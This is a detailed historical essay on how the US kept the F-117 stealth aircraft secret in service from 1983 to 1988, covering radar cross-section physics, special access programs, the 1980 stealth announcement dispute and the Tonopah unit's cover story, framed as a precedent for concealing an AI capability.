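# How the F-117 stealth aircraft stayed secret in service, 1983–1988, and whether an AI capability could be hidden the same way

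## What was the F-117, and what exactly was kept secret?

The F-117A Nighthawk was a single-seat American attack aircraft that Lockheed designed to evade radar and bomb heavily defended targets at night. According to *F-117A Nighthawk*, a fact sheet from the Air Force's Air Combat Command, it was the world's first operational aircraft designed around stealth. Stealth, or low observability, means designing a vehicle so that radar and other sensors detect it only at short range or not at all. A unit in Nevada was ready to fly the F-117 in combat from October 1983, but the Pentagon did not admit that the aircraft existed until 10 November 1988.

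Those five years make the F-117 a natural precedent for whether a government or a company could use a powerful AI system without outsiders learning of it. The precedent is narrower than the dates suggest, because Pentagon officials had announced in August 1980 that stealth aircraft were possible and that some had already flown. They continued to hide the fact that a combat unit had such an aircraft, and how the aircraft worked.

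### How radar detects an aircraft

A radar transmits radio energy and detects the small part that a target sends back. *The Radar Range Equation*, a US Air Force Academy lesson, traces the power to the target and back. A transmitter of power P feeds an antenna, which concentrates the energy into a beam by a factor G, called the gain. Each square metre at a target at range R receives PG/(4πR²), because the beam spreads as if over a sphere of area 4πR².

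The target intercepts some of this power and scatters it. Engineers measure how much with the radar cross section, written σ and given in square metres. It is the area that would have to catch the incoming beam, and re-radiate it equally in all directions, to produce the echo that the radar actually receives. The echo spreads over a second sphere on the way back, and the antenna catches it with an effective area of Gλ²/(4π), where λ is the wavelength. For a radar that sends and receives with the same antenna, this gives:

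received power = P G² λ² σ / ((4π)³ R⁴)

The fourth power of R comes from the two journeys, each of which thins the signal by R². A radar can register a target only if the echo reaches some minimum strength, S. Setting the received power equal to S and solving for R gives the greatest distance at which detection is possible:

maximum range = (P G² λ² σ / ((4π)³ S))^(1/4)

For a given radar, only the cross section σ changes from one aircraft to the next, so detection range varies with the fourth root of σ. Halving the cross section only reduces detection range to 84% of its previous value. The cross section has to shrink by a factor of hundreds or thousands to make a tactical difference.

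| Cut in radar cross section | Detection range left | Ground area covered by the radar |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 56% | 32% |
| 100-fold | 32% | 10% |
| 1,000-fold | 18% | 3% |
| 10,000-fold | 10% | 1% |

The last column falls faster because area is proportional to the square of range. When the range shrinks, radars that were spaced so that their circles overlapped have wide gaps between them.

USAFA's worked example uses a radar that detects a target with a radar cross-section of one square metre at 472 km. Cutting that cross-section a thousandfold reduces the detection range to about 84 km. At the F-117's top speed of 646 miles per hour, the warning time falls from 27 minutes to roughly five. The defender can try to recover the lost range by increasing transmitter power, but range also grows only with the fourth root of power. Doubling the range therefore takes sixteen times the power,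 and cancelling a thousandfold cut in cross-section takes a thousand times the power.

IEEE's *Radar cross section* explains that an aircraft's cross section depends on its shape, its surface material, the radar frequency and the angle of view, so it is not the same as physical size. In an example from RF Cafe's *Radar cross section*, a typical bomber has a cross section of slightly more than one square metre from its most favourable angles and 100 from the side, and in certain circumstances it may exceed 1,000. Any single figure for an aircraft is therefore a simplification. Airman Magazine's *The F-117 Nighthawk* gives the best-known figure for the F-117, a cross section "smaller than a marble". A marble 16 mm across has a cross section of about 0.0002 square metres, which the radar in the worked example would detect at some 56 km. Since the magazine gives neither an angle nor a frequency,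 the comparison indicates an order of magnitude at most.

### Flat panels, absorbent coatings and details

A flat metal panel reflects a radar beam much as a mirror reflects torchlight. Most of the energy leaves in one direction, away from the receiver unless the panel squarely faces the radar. A rounded fuselage nearly always has some patch that reflects the beam straight back to the radar, so Lockheed built the F-117 out of flat facets at odd angles. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Black Jet* (1990) describes the other main measures. A coating over the airframe absorbs part of the beam. The engines sit deep in the fuselage, and screened intakes cover their turbine blades, which reflect radar strongly.

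The F-117 had flat facets partly because of the limits of computers at the time. Lockheed's designers relied on a program called Echo 1, which predicted a shape's radar return from established mathematics, including the published work of the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev. *Stealth*, a history by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, notes that Echo 1 could calculate in only two dimensions, and that this pushed the designers towards flat surfaces rather than smoothly curved ones. Northrop's later B-2 bomber also achieved a low radar return, but with curved surfaces.

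The F-117's stealth depended on small parts as well as on its shape and coating. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Skunk Works Fielded Stealth* (1992), much of what engineers from the Skunk Works, Lockheed's advanced projects division, recalled concerns doors, hinges and probes. The four small air-data tubes on the nose took about three years to design. Engineers made the edges of the underside access panels parallel to the trailing edge of the wing, so that any echo from a door would blend with the wing's faint return. For the openings of the infrared and laser turrets, they first tried sheets of gallium arsenide at $500,000 each, then settled on a stainless steel mesh that blocked radar but let infrared and laser light through. They also found that bombs could fall safely with the loading sling stowed inside the bay, which cut the time the aircraft was exposed to radar during an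 attack by a factor of five.

Radar was one of seven signatures on the designers' list, along with infrared, visual, contrails, engine smoke, acoustic and electromagnetic. A flattened, cooled exhaust removed much of the heat signature. The aircraft could still be detected. "You're not making these things invisible," Benjamin Lambeth of the RAND Corporation told the magazine; the aim was for detection to come too late to be useful.

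Almost everything else came from existing aircraft. The engines were derived from those of the Navy's F/A-18, the flight-control computers came from the F-16, and the navigation system came from the B-52. This lowered the technical risk and confined the sensitive knowledge to a fairly small part of the aircraft, above all its outline, which any clear photograph would reveal.

### From Have Blue to a combat unit

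The programme began with a 1974 Pentagon advisory study that identified Soviet networks of radars and missiles as a serious threat to American aircraft. DARPA asked five companies how small an aircraft's radar signature would have to be to escape detection at useful ranges, and whether they could build such an aircraft. Lockheed was not among the five. It had already cut the radar cross section of its A-12 and SR-71 spy planes by a factor of about a hundred, but the A-12 was a CIA project and DARPA did not know about it. Lockheed joined the study on a one-dollar contract after the CIA allowed it to disclose some of this work.

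Tests of models on radar ranges followed. During one demonstration, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the screen stayed blank until a crow landed on Lockheed's model and a visiting officer said he could see something. Lockheed beat Northrop in the final competition and in 1976 took on the construction of two demonstrators, code-named Have Blue. The government offered $20 million, and Lockheed's board put in another $10 million. Management of the program moved from DARPA to an Air Force special projects office to tighten security.

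*December 1st is an historic day for "stealth" fighters*, an Air Force history by Ponder, says Have Blue had to confirm in flight the low signatures shown in ground tests, fly acceptably, and prove that the computer models could predict how an aircraft would look to radar in the air. The first demonstrator flew on 1 December 1977 from Groom Lake, the Nevada test site better known as Area 51. A transport had carried it there at night, in pieces, and the crew did not learn what their cargo was until years later. Both demonstrators crashed, one in 1978 and the other in 1979, but by then the flights had met every aim.

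| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1976 | Lockheed takes on the Have Blue demonstrators |
| 1 December 1977 | First Have Blue flight |
| 16 November 1978 | Lockheed receives the F-117 development contract |
| 22 August 1980 | The Pentagon announces stealth technology, without naming any aircraft |
| 18 June 1981 | First F-117 flight |
| August 1982 | Deliveries to the Air Force begin |
| 26 October 1983 | Initial operational capability |
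| 10 November 1988 | The Pentagon acknowledges the F-117 |
| July 1990 | Lockheed delivers the last of 59 aircraft |

Initial operational capability is the point at which a unit has enough equipment and trained people to use a weapon in combat. Lockheed and the Air Force postponed some of the F-117's tests to reach that point sooner, and were still completing them years later. The delivery dates, from Air Force News' *F-117 stealth fighter logs 150,000 hours* (1998), show that the factory was still producing aircraft throughout the five years the F-117 served in secret, so security had to cover a production line as well as an air base.

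### Special access programs

The legal instrument for this kind of concealment is the special access program. The Department of Defense's *Management, Administration, and Oversight of DoD Special Access Programs* (2024) defines it as a set of security measures beyond those normally required for information at the same classification level. Even a high clearance is not enough to gain access. Under the Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Policy* (2024), officials admit people one at a time. Each person must have a need to know, the right clearance and a satisfactory personal record, and must contribute to the program's work or its oversight. Officials must also keep the number of people admitted to the minimum necessary.

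Such programs are either acknowledged or unacknowledged. Officials may confirm that an acknowledged program exists while withholding its details. The very existence of an unacknowledged, or "black", program is classified, and nobody may confirm it to a person who lacks access. The secretary of defense can also "waive" normal reporting to Congress for an unacknowledged program. Only the chair, the ranking member, the staff directors and one security manager on the defence and intelligence committees then have access.

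These are today's rules, but the stealth effort already had their essential features. William Perry, then the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, said in *Statement by William J. Perry* (1980) that the protection the Pentagon gave the effort in 1977 extended to "classifying the very existence of such a program". President Carter credited the decision to Harold Brown, the secretary of defense, in a transcript held by the American Presidency Project. According to Pioneers of Stealth's *The Advent of Stealth*, a brochure by veterans of the work, Perry ordered the Air Force to "make the program black". The same rules still applied once the aircraft entered service. Richelson's (2013) collection of documents includes Air Force reports on F-117 crashes in 1986 and 1987, both marked "Secret/Special Access Required".

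According to Pioneers of Stealth, the 1978 security plan aimed to protect the technology for only three to five years, which would have run out at about the time the first unit became operational. The US government did not officially acknowledge the aircraft until almost exactly ten years after the development contract.

### Feasibility, fielding and technical secrecy

Several kinds of secrecy surrounded the F-117, and they began and ended at different times. Feasibility secrecy hides the fact that something can be done. While it holds, an opponent has little reason to start a rival project or look for a countermeasure (a change in equipment or tactics that would cancel the new capability). Fielding secrecy hides the fact that a working system is in service, even if everyone knows the technology is possible. It leaves the opponent unsure whether its war plans need to account for the threat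 this year or in the next decade. Technical secrecy hides how the system works and how well it performs, which an engineer would need to know to design a countermeasure.

| Year | State of the programme | Feasibility | Fielding | Technical detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | Have Blue makes its first flight | Secret | Nothing in service to hide | Secret |
| 1981 | The F-117 makes its first flight | Public | Not yet in service; aircraft and schedule secret | Secret |
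| 1985 | A unit has been combat-ready for two years | Public | Secret | Secret |
| 1989 | Officially acknowledged | Public | Public | Largely secret |

In 1977, every air force knew that a designer could shrink a radar echo. Brown said in Air Force Magazine's *Pentagon News Conference* (1980) that American cruise missiles already had about a hundredth of the radar cross section of the B-1 bomber, and that stealth involved no new law of science. The secret was that designers could reduce an aircraft's echo so much further that existing air defences could not successfully engage it.

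By the F-117's first flight in 1981, the public knew that stealth aircraft were feasible. But Perry had said that technical and fielding details would stay classified, including the techniques, how well each one worked, and the characteristics, funding and operational dates of particular aircraft.

The situation in 1985 matters most for the precedent. Anyone who followed the news could know from the secretary of defense that the United States could build aircraft that Soviet defences would struggle to stop, but officials would not confirm that a unit in Nevada already had them. During the F-117's five hidden years in service, the secrets were its deployment and its technical details, so it is not an example of a combat-ready weapon whose very possibility was unknown.

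The government acknowledged in 1988 that the F-117 was in service, but its technical details came out slowly. At first, the Air Force released only a single photograph, taken at an oblique angle. Five months later, according to Aviation Week's *Unveiling The Stealth Fighter*, the magazine printed a grainy telephoto picture that showed the full silhouette, including the sweep of the wings and the W-shaped trailing edge. The public got its first close look in April 1990, when two F-117s flew into Nellis Air Force Base near Las Vegas. Officials there still would not say what munitions the aircraft carried or whether its pilots used night-vision goggles.

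## Why was stealth announced in 1980 while the aircraft stayed hidden?

Defense Secretary Harold Brown and his research chief, William Perry, said they announced stealth in August 1980 because leaks had made it impossible to deny, and because admitting that the technology existed would help them protect its details. A House subcommittee investigated and concluded that they had done it to make the Carter administration look good in an election year. The credibility of Brown and Perry's explanation depends largely on how much had already leaked, and stealth had been appearing in print, on and off, for four years.

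### How an open project became secret

On 23 July 1976 the trade publication Aerospace Daily reported that Kelly Johnson, who had designed the U-2 and SR-71 spy planes, was building a one-man "Stealth" aircraft at Lockheed's plant in Burbank, California. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *'Stealth' plane*, published four years later, the report also said that the aircraft weighed 12,000 pounds, that DARPA was sponsoring it and that the project would cost $90 million. The description fits Have Blue, although the government and Lockheed had committed only $30 million to its two demonstrators.

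The stealth programme's existence was not yet secret when Aerospace Daily reported it. Carter (1980), in *Perth Amboy, New Jersey Informal Exchange With Reporters*, said it was unclassified when he took office in January 1977. Officials had testified about the work in public, and the government had published the development contract. Carter said the decision to classify it came in the spring of 1977, while Perry said it came that summer, once the technology's promise was clear. According to War on the Rocks, a national security website, Perry insisted on the strictest classification partly because the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, urged it.

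The new restrictions came too late to hide what Aerospace Daily had printed, but the most valuable information did not yet exist in 1976. Readers that year could learn that Lockheed was trying to build a stealth aircraft. By late 1977, officials had good reason to think it would work and were raising the budget tenfold.

For the next three years almost nothing about stealth appeared in the press. The House Armed Services Committee's *Leaks of Classified National Defense Information* (1981), the report of the subcommittee's inquiry, gives much of the credit to Benjamin Schemmer, the editor of the Armed Forces Journal. In June 1978 he wrote a fairly detailed article on the subject from unclassified sources, but he agreed not to publish it when the Pentagon asked. Secrecy in those years therefore depended partly on an editor's goodwill, and Perry knew from the episode how much a reporter could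 piece together without classified documents.

Some information stayed public anyway. *Brown Says Plane Report Was Aimed to Hide Details* (Burt, 1980) described an entry in the September 1979 edition of Jane's All the World's Aircraft, the standard reference work. The entry covered a single-seat Lockheed aircraft for reconnaissance and attack, with low radar, infrared and optical signatures, which had probably first flown in 1977. Newspapers had also written about an "invisible bomber" in March 1979, based on an official arms control document. Brown answered "Then why are you all here?" when a reporter later suggested to him that stealth had hardly been a secret.

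### The leaks of summer 1980

In late spring 1980 Perry increased the number of members and officials of Congress who knew about stealth to more than a hundred. Until then, according to Air Force Magazine's *The Invisible Airplane Issue* (1980), only a very small number of people on Capitol Hill had been briefed, and the expansion made the Air Force uneasy. It also came during a dispute over bombers. Carter had cancelled production of the B-1 in 1977, and Congress was now pressing for a new manned bomber by 1987. Some in Congress suspected that Perry was promoting stealth to prevent a bomber from being built with conventional technology.

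The first leak followed on 28 June, when the Washington Post described a secret bomber that enemy radar could not detect. Perry and Admiral Daniel Murphy, the Pentagon official responsible for protecting classified material, decided to ignore the story in the hope that nobody would pick it up. Perry then told Brown that they could not conceal the programme's existence much longer, and that a controlled announcement would be better than a series of leaks. He recommended keeping the programme classified for the time being while preparing new security rules in case of further leaks, and Brown agreed.

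More leaks came in the week of 10 August. Aviation Week mentioned a stealth bomber on the 11th. On the 14th a front-page Washington Post article on the subject claimed that Carter would commit to a new bomber to outmanoeuvre his Republican opponents. ABC News covered it as well. Perry sent Brown the new rules on the day of the Post article.

The events of the next few days caused most of the administration's later trouble. On 18 August Perry offered Schemmer a briefing for publication, giving as his reason that Schemmer had held back his earlier article. Schemmer testified that Perry seemed anxious to have the story in print by the 21st. On 20 August Perry briefed the House Armed Services Committee and told its members that absolute secrecy was essential. That evening ABC broadcast several minutes on stealth with charts and drawings, and one member complained that viewers had received clearer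 information than the committee. Brown and Perry held their press conference on 22 August.

### What Brown and Perry confirmed

The transcript in Air Force Magazine shows that officials confirmed that stealth worked, that several different vehicles had flown, and that the Pentagon was developing a number of military aircraft with it. They also confirmed that a stealth bomber was in the design stage. Brown expected stealth to defeat both the Soviet Union's existing air defences and any it could deploy during the rest of the decade. Perry added that the results did not come from any single technique, and that an aircraft had to be designed from the ground up to take full advantage of them.

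Perry then listed the five kinds of information that would stay at the highest level of classification: the stealth techniques themselves, how successful each had been, and the characteristics, funding and schedules of specific vehicles. Classifying the last three hid the F-117, which Lockheed was already developing. Under the new rules, officials could discuss stealth in general while refusing to say which aircraft were coming, or when.

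Reporters immediately tested how much officials would say. One asked whether Lockheed's Skunk Works was involved, and Brown replied that he would not name contractors because the names would help outsiders focus their enquiries. Another asked about a published report that three test aircraft had crashed because of their unorthodox shape. Perry called the report incorrect. Asked whether there had been two crashes, Brown repeated that the report was incorrect and declined to discuss the test programme. Both Have Blue demonstrators had crashed, so the denial was accurate about the number but concealed the losses. When someone asked about fighters, Brown said only that "the same thing applies" to them as to bombers.

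### The argument for a "firebreak"

Brown and Perry blamed the leaks on the programme's growth. Perry's prepared statement said annual funding was a hundred times what it had been when the Pentagon decided to accelerate the work in 1977. Schemmer, in *US Has Been Flying Virtually Invisible Aircraft for Over Two Years*, put the starting figure at about $10 million a year, so a hundredfold rise would mean $1 billion. He wrote of "hundreds of millions", which suggests that Perry rounded up. Thousands of people now worked on stealth, by Carter's account, and Congress had to know what it was paying for. Defence aides told Burt (1980), for *U.S. Security and Politics*, that the need to ask Congress for more money the following year had made disclosure inevitable.

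Once the Post article was out, Brown told the subcommittee, he had three options:

| Option | Brown's judgement |
|---|---|
| Say nothing | Unworkable. Silence about a prominent story in a major newspaper would amount to confirmation, and reporters would compete for further details |
| Discredit the story | Wrong and not feasible. After Watergate, deceiving the public would damage trust in government, and the Soviet embassy read both publications closely |
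| Confirm that stealth existed | The best way to set strict new limits on what anyone could disclose |

He called the third option a "firebreak", after the strip of land foresters clear to stop a fire from spreading. Conceding that the programme existed would give officials a clear and defensible point at which to stop talking, and people inside the programme would know exactly what they still had to protect.

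Perry's testimony shows that he feared leaks of technical detail that would help Soviet engineers counter stealth. No such detail had appeared yet, and he and Hans Mark, the secretary of the Air Force, thought nothing published so far threatened the military value of stealth. But Schemmer had collected some technical detail in 1978, and Perry expected other reporters to do the same once they were competing for the story. He thought the announcement was coming anyway and the August leaks had brought it forward by a few months. The senior official who briefed Schemmer gave a different impression. According to the article, Brown had hoped to keep the news quiet for at least another year, or until well after the aircraft were in service.

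### The argument against confirmation

General Richard Ellis commanded the Strategic Air Command, whose crews would fly any stealth bomber. When he read the Post story, he cabled the Air Force's chief of staff, General Lew Allen. He wrote that giving the Soviets years of warning about a system they had to counter would "sound the death knell of that system". He asked for immediate action to discredit the story, the option Brown rejected. Ellis testified that Allen shared his view of the danger.

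The subcommittee agreed with Ellis and concluded that the press conference was a serious mistake that had damaged national security, because official confirmation is far more useful to an adversary than rumour. Before the press conference, the Soviet case for new radars and missiles, which would cost billions of dollars and take years to develop, rested on a few press reports that might be wrong, exaggerated or planted. Brown removed much of that doubt when he said that the aircraft had flown and that existing defences could not stop them. The subcommittee believed a stealth bomber was at least ten years away, which would give the Soviets time to copy the technology and prepare countermeasures.

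The subcommittee's members also disputed Brown's view of silence. They could not see how a plain "no comment" would have attracted more attention or done more harm than the press conference, which had increased public interest in stealth. Samuel Stratton, the chairman, told Brown that "protecting information by giving a little bit out is a strange strategy". The House Armed Services Committee report recommended "no comment" as the standard response to leaks of vital secrets. It also recommended that no single official, even the secretary of defense, should be able to declassify such secrets. Brown had that power over stealth because he had classified it himself, and the subcommittee received no document showing when or why he had lifted the classification.

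Brown's critics made different complaints. William Van Cleave, Ronald Reagan's senior defence adviser, argued that the announcement compromised whatever prospects the programme had, and that the administration had grossly exaggerated how well stealth was known to work. If the second charge was right, Brown had misled the Soviets as well as warned them, which makes the damage harder to judge.

### Was the motive electoral?

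The subcommittee concluded that the administration held the press conference to make itself look good before the election, and that limiting the damage from leaks was a pretext. Stratton was a Democrat, and the members approved the report without objection on 3 February 1981, so the conclusion was not the result of a simple party-line vote.

The circumstances looked bad for the administration. Republicans were attacking Carter as weak on defence, with the cancelled B-1 as a main example. The briefing for Schemmer was even more awkward, because he had told Perry that releasing the information was irresponsible, and he told the subcommittee that the briefing was "a directed leak for political purposes", according to *Recipient of Leak on 'Stealth' Calls It a Political Move* (1980) in the Washington Post. The Pentagon did not ask for an investigation of the August leaks until the 26th, the day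 before the hearings began. *'Leaking' for Political Gain* (1980), an editorial in the Des Moines Register, contrasted this with the administration's response to a leak about arms sales to Morocco, when senior officials had to face the FBI and sign affidavits.

Elmo Zumwalt, a retired admiral and former head of the Navy, testified that, according to sources in the Pentagon and the White House, Carter had ordered the original leaks to create an excuse for the announcement. Zumwalt named David Aaron, a national security aide, as the source of the Post story of 14 August.

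The administration denied all of it. Carter told the subcommittee in writing that neither he nor his staff had disclosed classified information to unauthorised people, and that he had approved Brown's decision but had not initiated it. He told reporters that the programme's existence was all that anyone had revealed, and that the Aviation Week item had been critical of his administration. In the White House's *Charges Against the President and Administration Officials by Admiral Elmo R. Zumwalt* (1980), the press secretary called Zumwalt a Reagan partisan and pointed out that George Wilson of the Post had denied that Aaron was his source. Aaron also denied it in an affidavit, but The Washington Post's *White House Aide Declines to Testify on Stealth Leaks* (1980) reported that when the subcommittee called him, he stayed away on Carter's orders.

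Carter asked the Justice Department and the FBI to find the leaker, according to *F.B.I. probe of leak* (1980) in New Zealand's The Press. Investigators had not settled whether the leak was authorised when the Armed Forces Journal's January 1981 issue went to press. The subcommittee said it lacked the evidence to decide whether Zumwalt was right, so its finding about electoral motive covers the press conference but not the origin of the leaks.

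Even that finding goes further than the evidence requires. Perry testified that after the June leak, before the August stories appeared, he had recommended preparing for disclosure. If so, the administration had a security reason to act, though the election campaign could still have influenced how prominently it announced stealth. At the press conference, Brown also gave a reason that had little to do with protecting secrets. He wanted to correct the suggestion that a stealth bomber had influenced the decision to cancel the B-1, since no such bomber was yet in design in 1977. Air Force Magazine's *A Tale of Two Bombers* reports that Carter had learned of a secret stealth bomber project after his election, which complicates Brown's correction.

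The Schemmer briefing is the hardest fact to explain as damage limitation. A security official trying to stop a leak has little reason to give a journalist new material and hurry him into print. Perry could answer that Schemmer already knew most of it, and the subcommittee accepted that the briefing contained only part of what was in Schemmer's unpublished article. But the resulting story went further than those in the Post or Aviation Week in one important respect.

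### The bomber drew attention, and the fighter stayed hidden

Schemmer reported that several tactical versions of the new aircraft were in production, meaning fighters and other battlefield aircraft rather than long-range nuclear bombers. He wrote that none was operational, but that the Pentagon was considering bringing them into service unusually early. He also cited a senior official who expected stealth aircraft to make up about a tenth of American military aviation by 1990, or 300 to 400 aircraft. A cover note on the government's copy mentions Schemmer's "glee" that the other leaks had left out fighters.

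He was right that a tactical aircraft existed, but his numbers were far too high, since Lockheed built only 59 F-117s. In the public argument, though, Ellis, the subcommittee and both election campaigns were concerned with a bomber that would not enter service for years. The ten years of warning that alarmed them did not apply to the F-117. It was combat-ready 38 months after the press conference, and Brown had not told the Soviets how soon to expect a stealth aircraft.

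The later history of the F-117 offers some support to both sides. Brown had argued that "no comment" would amount to confirmation. Yet the Pentagon refused for years to acknowledge a Lockheed stealth fighter, as *What You Don't See Is What You Get* describes, even though Schemmer's readers had learned in 1980 that something like it was coming. That supports the subcommittee's belief that an unconfirmed report leaves an adversary uncertain. Brown's defenders can reply that officials could more easily stay silent about one aircraft once they had stopped denying the technology behind it. There is no comparable case in which the Pentagon stayed silent about both, so the historical record cannot settle the point.

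Perry's line protected technical detail better than anything else. A Newsweek article that the government filed along with Schemmer's said that stealth designers avoided flat surfaces and sharp corners, and mentioned a plan for an aircraft shaped like a manta ray. Time inferred that the aircraft must be "slickly streamlined". An engineer who relied on these descriptions would not have pictured the F-117, with its flat facets.

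The firebreak was less effective at stopping leaks about where the work was being done and by whom. Within three weeks of the press conference, NZPA's *U.S. tests first 'invisible' plane* cited unnamed sources who described a Lockheed prototype that had been flying for about two years from a secret desert base in Nevada. The sources had the company and the state right, but they called the aircraft a bomber and credited Boeing with the design. Funding stayed secret for longer. In 1985, General Lawrence Skantze was still defending the decision to withhold even the stealth bomber's total cost, according to Air Force Magazine's *Gains and Gaps in Strategic Forces*.

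Brown told reporters it was "hard to believe that you can have things operational for very long" without some details getting out, but he promised to protect them for as long as possible. Details of the F-117 did get out, but the Air Force operated it for five years before any official admitted it existed.

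## How did a combat unit train and fly in secret?

The unit that flew the F-117 existed openly under a false description. Tactical Air Command, which ran the Air Force's fighters, set up the 4450th Tactical Group in October 1979, twenty months before the F-117's first flight. According to the Nevada Aerospace Hall of Fame, the group's official headquarters was Nellis Air Force Base, near Las Vegas, and its official job was to test avionics (aircraft electronics) for the A-7, an ageing attack jet. It actually worked from a remote airfield at Tonopah, in central Nevada, and its job was to turn the F-117 into a usable weapon.

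### Recruiting pilots for a job they could not know about

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Secret Doings at Tonopah* (1993) follows Al Whitley, the first of the group's pilots to fly the F-117, from his recruitment. In autumn 1980 Whitley was a major teaching at the Fighter Weapons School at Nellis. He was told, without explanation, to report to a room in the visiting officers' quarters at a set hour. Colonel Bob Jackson, the group's commander, opened the door a few inches, took his identity card and shut the door before letting him in. Jackson asked whether Whitley would put off staff college, stay at Nellis and return to flying A-7s, which he had flown in Vietnam. He took no questions and wanted a decision before Whitley left the room, so Whitley could not discuss it with his wife. Whitley accepted, partly because his family could keep their house and he could keep flying.

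By 1990 the Air Force described everyone in the unit as a volunteer who had passed a thorough screening, but Whitley had volunteered to fly A-7s, not F-117s.

The first recruits had gathered by early 1981 in an isolated corner of Nellis known as the Lake Mead Base. Their superiors told them they were preparing a unit to test A-7 weapon systems, and had them take over A-7s from a base in Louisiana and write a training course. Some of this made little sense to the recruits, because the A-7 was being phased out, the Air Force was paying for classified communications in one small building, and most of the arriving pilots were combat veterans. Jackson did not tolerate speculation, even inside the group.

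Officers then told pilots about the real mission one at a time, when a superior judged each man ready. Whitley waited a few months before the director of operations showed him drawings of the F-117 and a photograph of a ground-test model. The wait served as a probation, during which a recruit who talked too much could have revealed only that an odd A-7 unit existed. The only person at Nellis outside the group who knew its true mission was the general in charge of the Fighter Weapons Center.

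Admission to the unit became less personal as it grew. Brad Smith, an avionics technician who joined in May 1988, recalled his briefing in Jalopnik's *Keeping Stealth Stealthy*. Officials gathered his group in a secure room at Nellis, had them sign a stack of papers and showed them a film of the aircraft. The briefer made them repeat the word "stealth" three times and told them never to say it again. Smith understood from one of the papers that he could be executed for revealing secrets. Pilots who left the programme had to sign a further pledge of silence.

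### A cover story with real aircraft

The A-7 was good cover because the group actually trained in it, so anyone watching the flight line saw a unit flying A-7s. Planners chose it because its cockpit and electronics resembled those planned for the F-117, so pilots could practise before Lockheed delivered any aircraft. A National Guard unit in Tucson, Arizona, taught newcomers to fly the A-7. They then spent about six months at Nellis flying the kinds of mission that the F-117 would fly.

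The names of the group's units fitted the cover story. The 37th Fighter Wing's *History and Lineage of the F-117A Stealth Fighter Organizations* (1991), an official history by the wing that later took over the aircraft, lists the two main flying squadrons as the 4450th and 4451st Test Squadrons. Each part of the group also had a code letter, such as P-Unit for the 4451st and S-Unit for the hospital. A separate unit, the 4461st Support Group, built and ran the base at Tonopah. Its stated purpose was to support "new activities programmed on the Northern Range Complex". Tactical Air Command placed it under the 4450th in 1985 but did not give it a matching name until January 1989, two months after the Pentagon acknowledged the F-117.

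The group also had to practise moving to other bases, as it would in a war, and it rehearsed with A-7s. In Jalopnik's *The F-117 Stealth Fighter Program Actually Had A 'Klingon Cloaking Device'*, retired colonel Doug Robinson recalled deployments to Florida, South Korea and Britain. In Florida, the Air Force's own counter-intelligence agents had orders to find out what the unit was really doing. Members of the group caught them before they reached the perimeter fence. The only oddity the agents had noticed was that some guests at a nearby motel were wearing cowboy boots and other western clothes. The group took more care about its clothing on later trips.

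The A-7 was nearly obsolete, so the heavy security around it needed its own explanation. Two sergeants turned the shell of a napalm bomb into a fake instrument pod with a lens, a pulsing red light and an array of antennas. The group hung it under the wing of an A-7 and called it the Klingon Cloaking Device, after the machine that hides spaceships in Star Trek. Onlookers could conclude that the guards were protecting the pod.

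Accounts differ on how long the cover story lasted. According to the 37th Fighter Wing history, the group trained on A-7s "under the guise" of avionics tests until 15 October 1982, the date of Whitley's first F-117 flight. Robinson describes the group using the same story on overseas deployments, which suggests it lasted longer. The A-7s stayed until January 1989.

### Tonopah and the weekly airlift

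Tonopah was a largely abandoned training field from the Second World War, at least 130 miles from Las Vegas. By the summer of 1981, Jackson's senior staff were spending more and more time there, preparing it for the first F-117s. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Air Force bought the early buildings from the oil company Chevron for $1.5 million and moved them from a drilling site in California. By 1990 the base had a 12,000-foot runway and 54 hangars. Staff slept at Man Camp, a 15-minute bus ride away, which had dormitories, a gymnasium and a bowling alley but no family housing.

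Families stayed in the Las Vegas area, and the contractor Key Air flew the workforce from Nellis to Tonopah and back every week in Boeing 727s. In 1990 the service provided 22,000 passenger trips a month on 300 flights. That is about 2,500 people making one round trip a week, which matches the number of military staff at the base. Most left on Monday and came home on Friday, at times that depended on their shift.

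Nobody in the unit could tell outsiders, including their spouses, where they had been or what they had done there. For five years Ann Whitley knew only that her husband left early on Monday and returned on Friday afternoon, and that she must never ask about the days between. She learned about the F-117 from the television news on 10 November 1988, with her husband sitting beside her. Another veteran recalled in Evergreen Museum's *Secrets, Sacrifice, and Stealth* that his wife had no idea where he went for four days each week. At work, crews could discuss the aircraft by telephone only on secure lines. The long commute also kept the job away from home. Kaufman points out in *Nighthawk pilots reflect on F-117's legacy* that nobody could take work back to Las Vegas or go into the office at the weekend.

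The airlift was easy to notice. Passenger jets stood beside the Nellis flight line every Monday and Friday, and many people on the base knew they took staff to Tonopah. Those people kept quiet, although the Air Force had not told them what the staff did there. Thousands of relatives also knew that a family member went away to the desert each week. The Air Force could accept this as long as none of these people could connect the trips with a stealth aircraft.

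### Hangars, darkness and satellites

Until late 1988 the group's F-117s made all their training flights from Tonopah at night. This was partly because the aircraft was designed for night attacks and partly for secrecy, as the change in working hours shows. In the early years crews often waited until an hour after sunset to begin work, but once the Pentagon had acknowledged the aircraft, they could start at sunset and also fly by day. Ground crews launched the aircraft with the lights out, carrying flashlights. Smith recalled walking with a hand held to his forehead to avoid injuring himself on an airframe he could barely see. New aircraft also arrived at night, inside a C-5, the Air Force's largest transport.

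The surrounding test range and its closed airspace kept the public away from the runway. But some training flights went well beyond the range, as the crash of an F-117 near Bakersfield, California, in July 1986 showed. On those routes, darkness was the main but imperfect protection against being seen from the ground. Barnett (2018) writes in *Remembering the F-117 Nighthawk* that Nevada folklore turned the aircraft into a UFO.

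A photographic satellite needs daylight and a clear view, so it would not record an aircraft that stayed in a hangar all day and came out only after dark. It would still record the new runway, the dormitories and dozens of hangars. Both Jalopnik articles describe the A-7s as a way to give Soviet analysts an ordinary explanation for these facilities. This is the articles' own interpretation, and neither cites an order or a plan, but it is plausible because the A-7s were the only aircraft in the group that could safely appear in a daytime photograph.

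American officials worried about overhead photography of secret airfields long before Tonopah. Richelson's collection includes a 1961 memo in which the CIA's inspector general warned that Area 51 was extremely vulnerable to unauthorised observation, including from the air. In 1962 another CIA official proposed photographing the site with an American U-2 or reconnaissance satellite to learn what the Soviets could deduce from similar pictures. In 1974 officials argued over whether to release a picture of the base that astronauts on the Skylab space station had taken by accident. The evidence for Tonopah is less direct and does not establish that crews followed a timetable of Soviet satellite passes. The ban on daytime flights would have made such a timetable less necessary.

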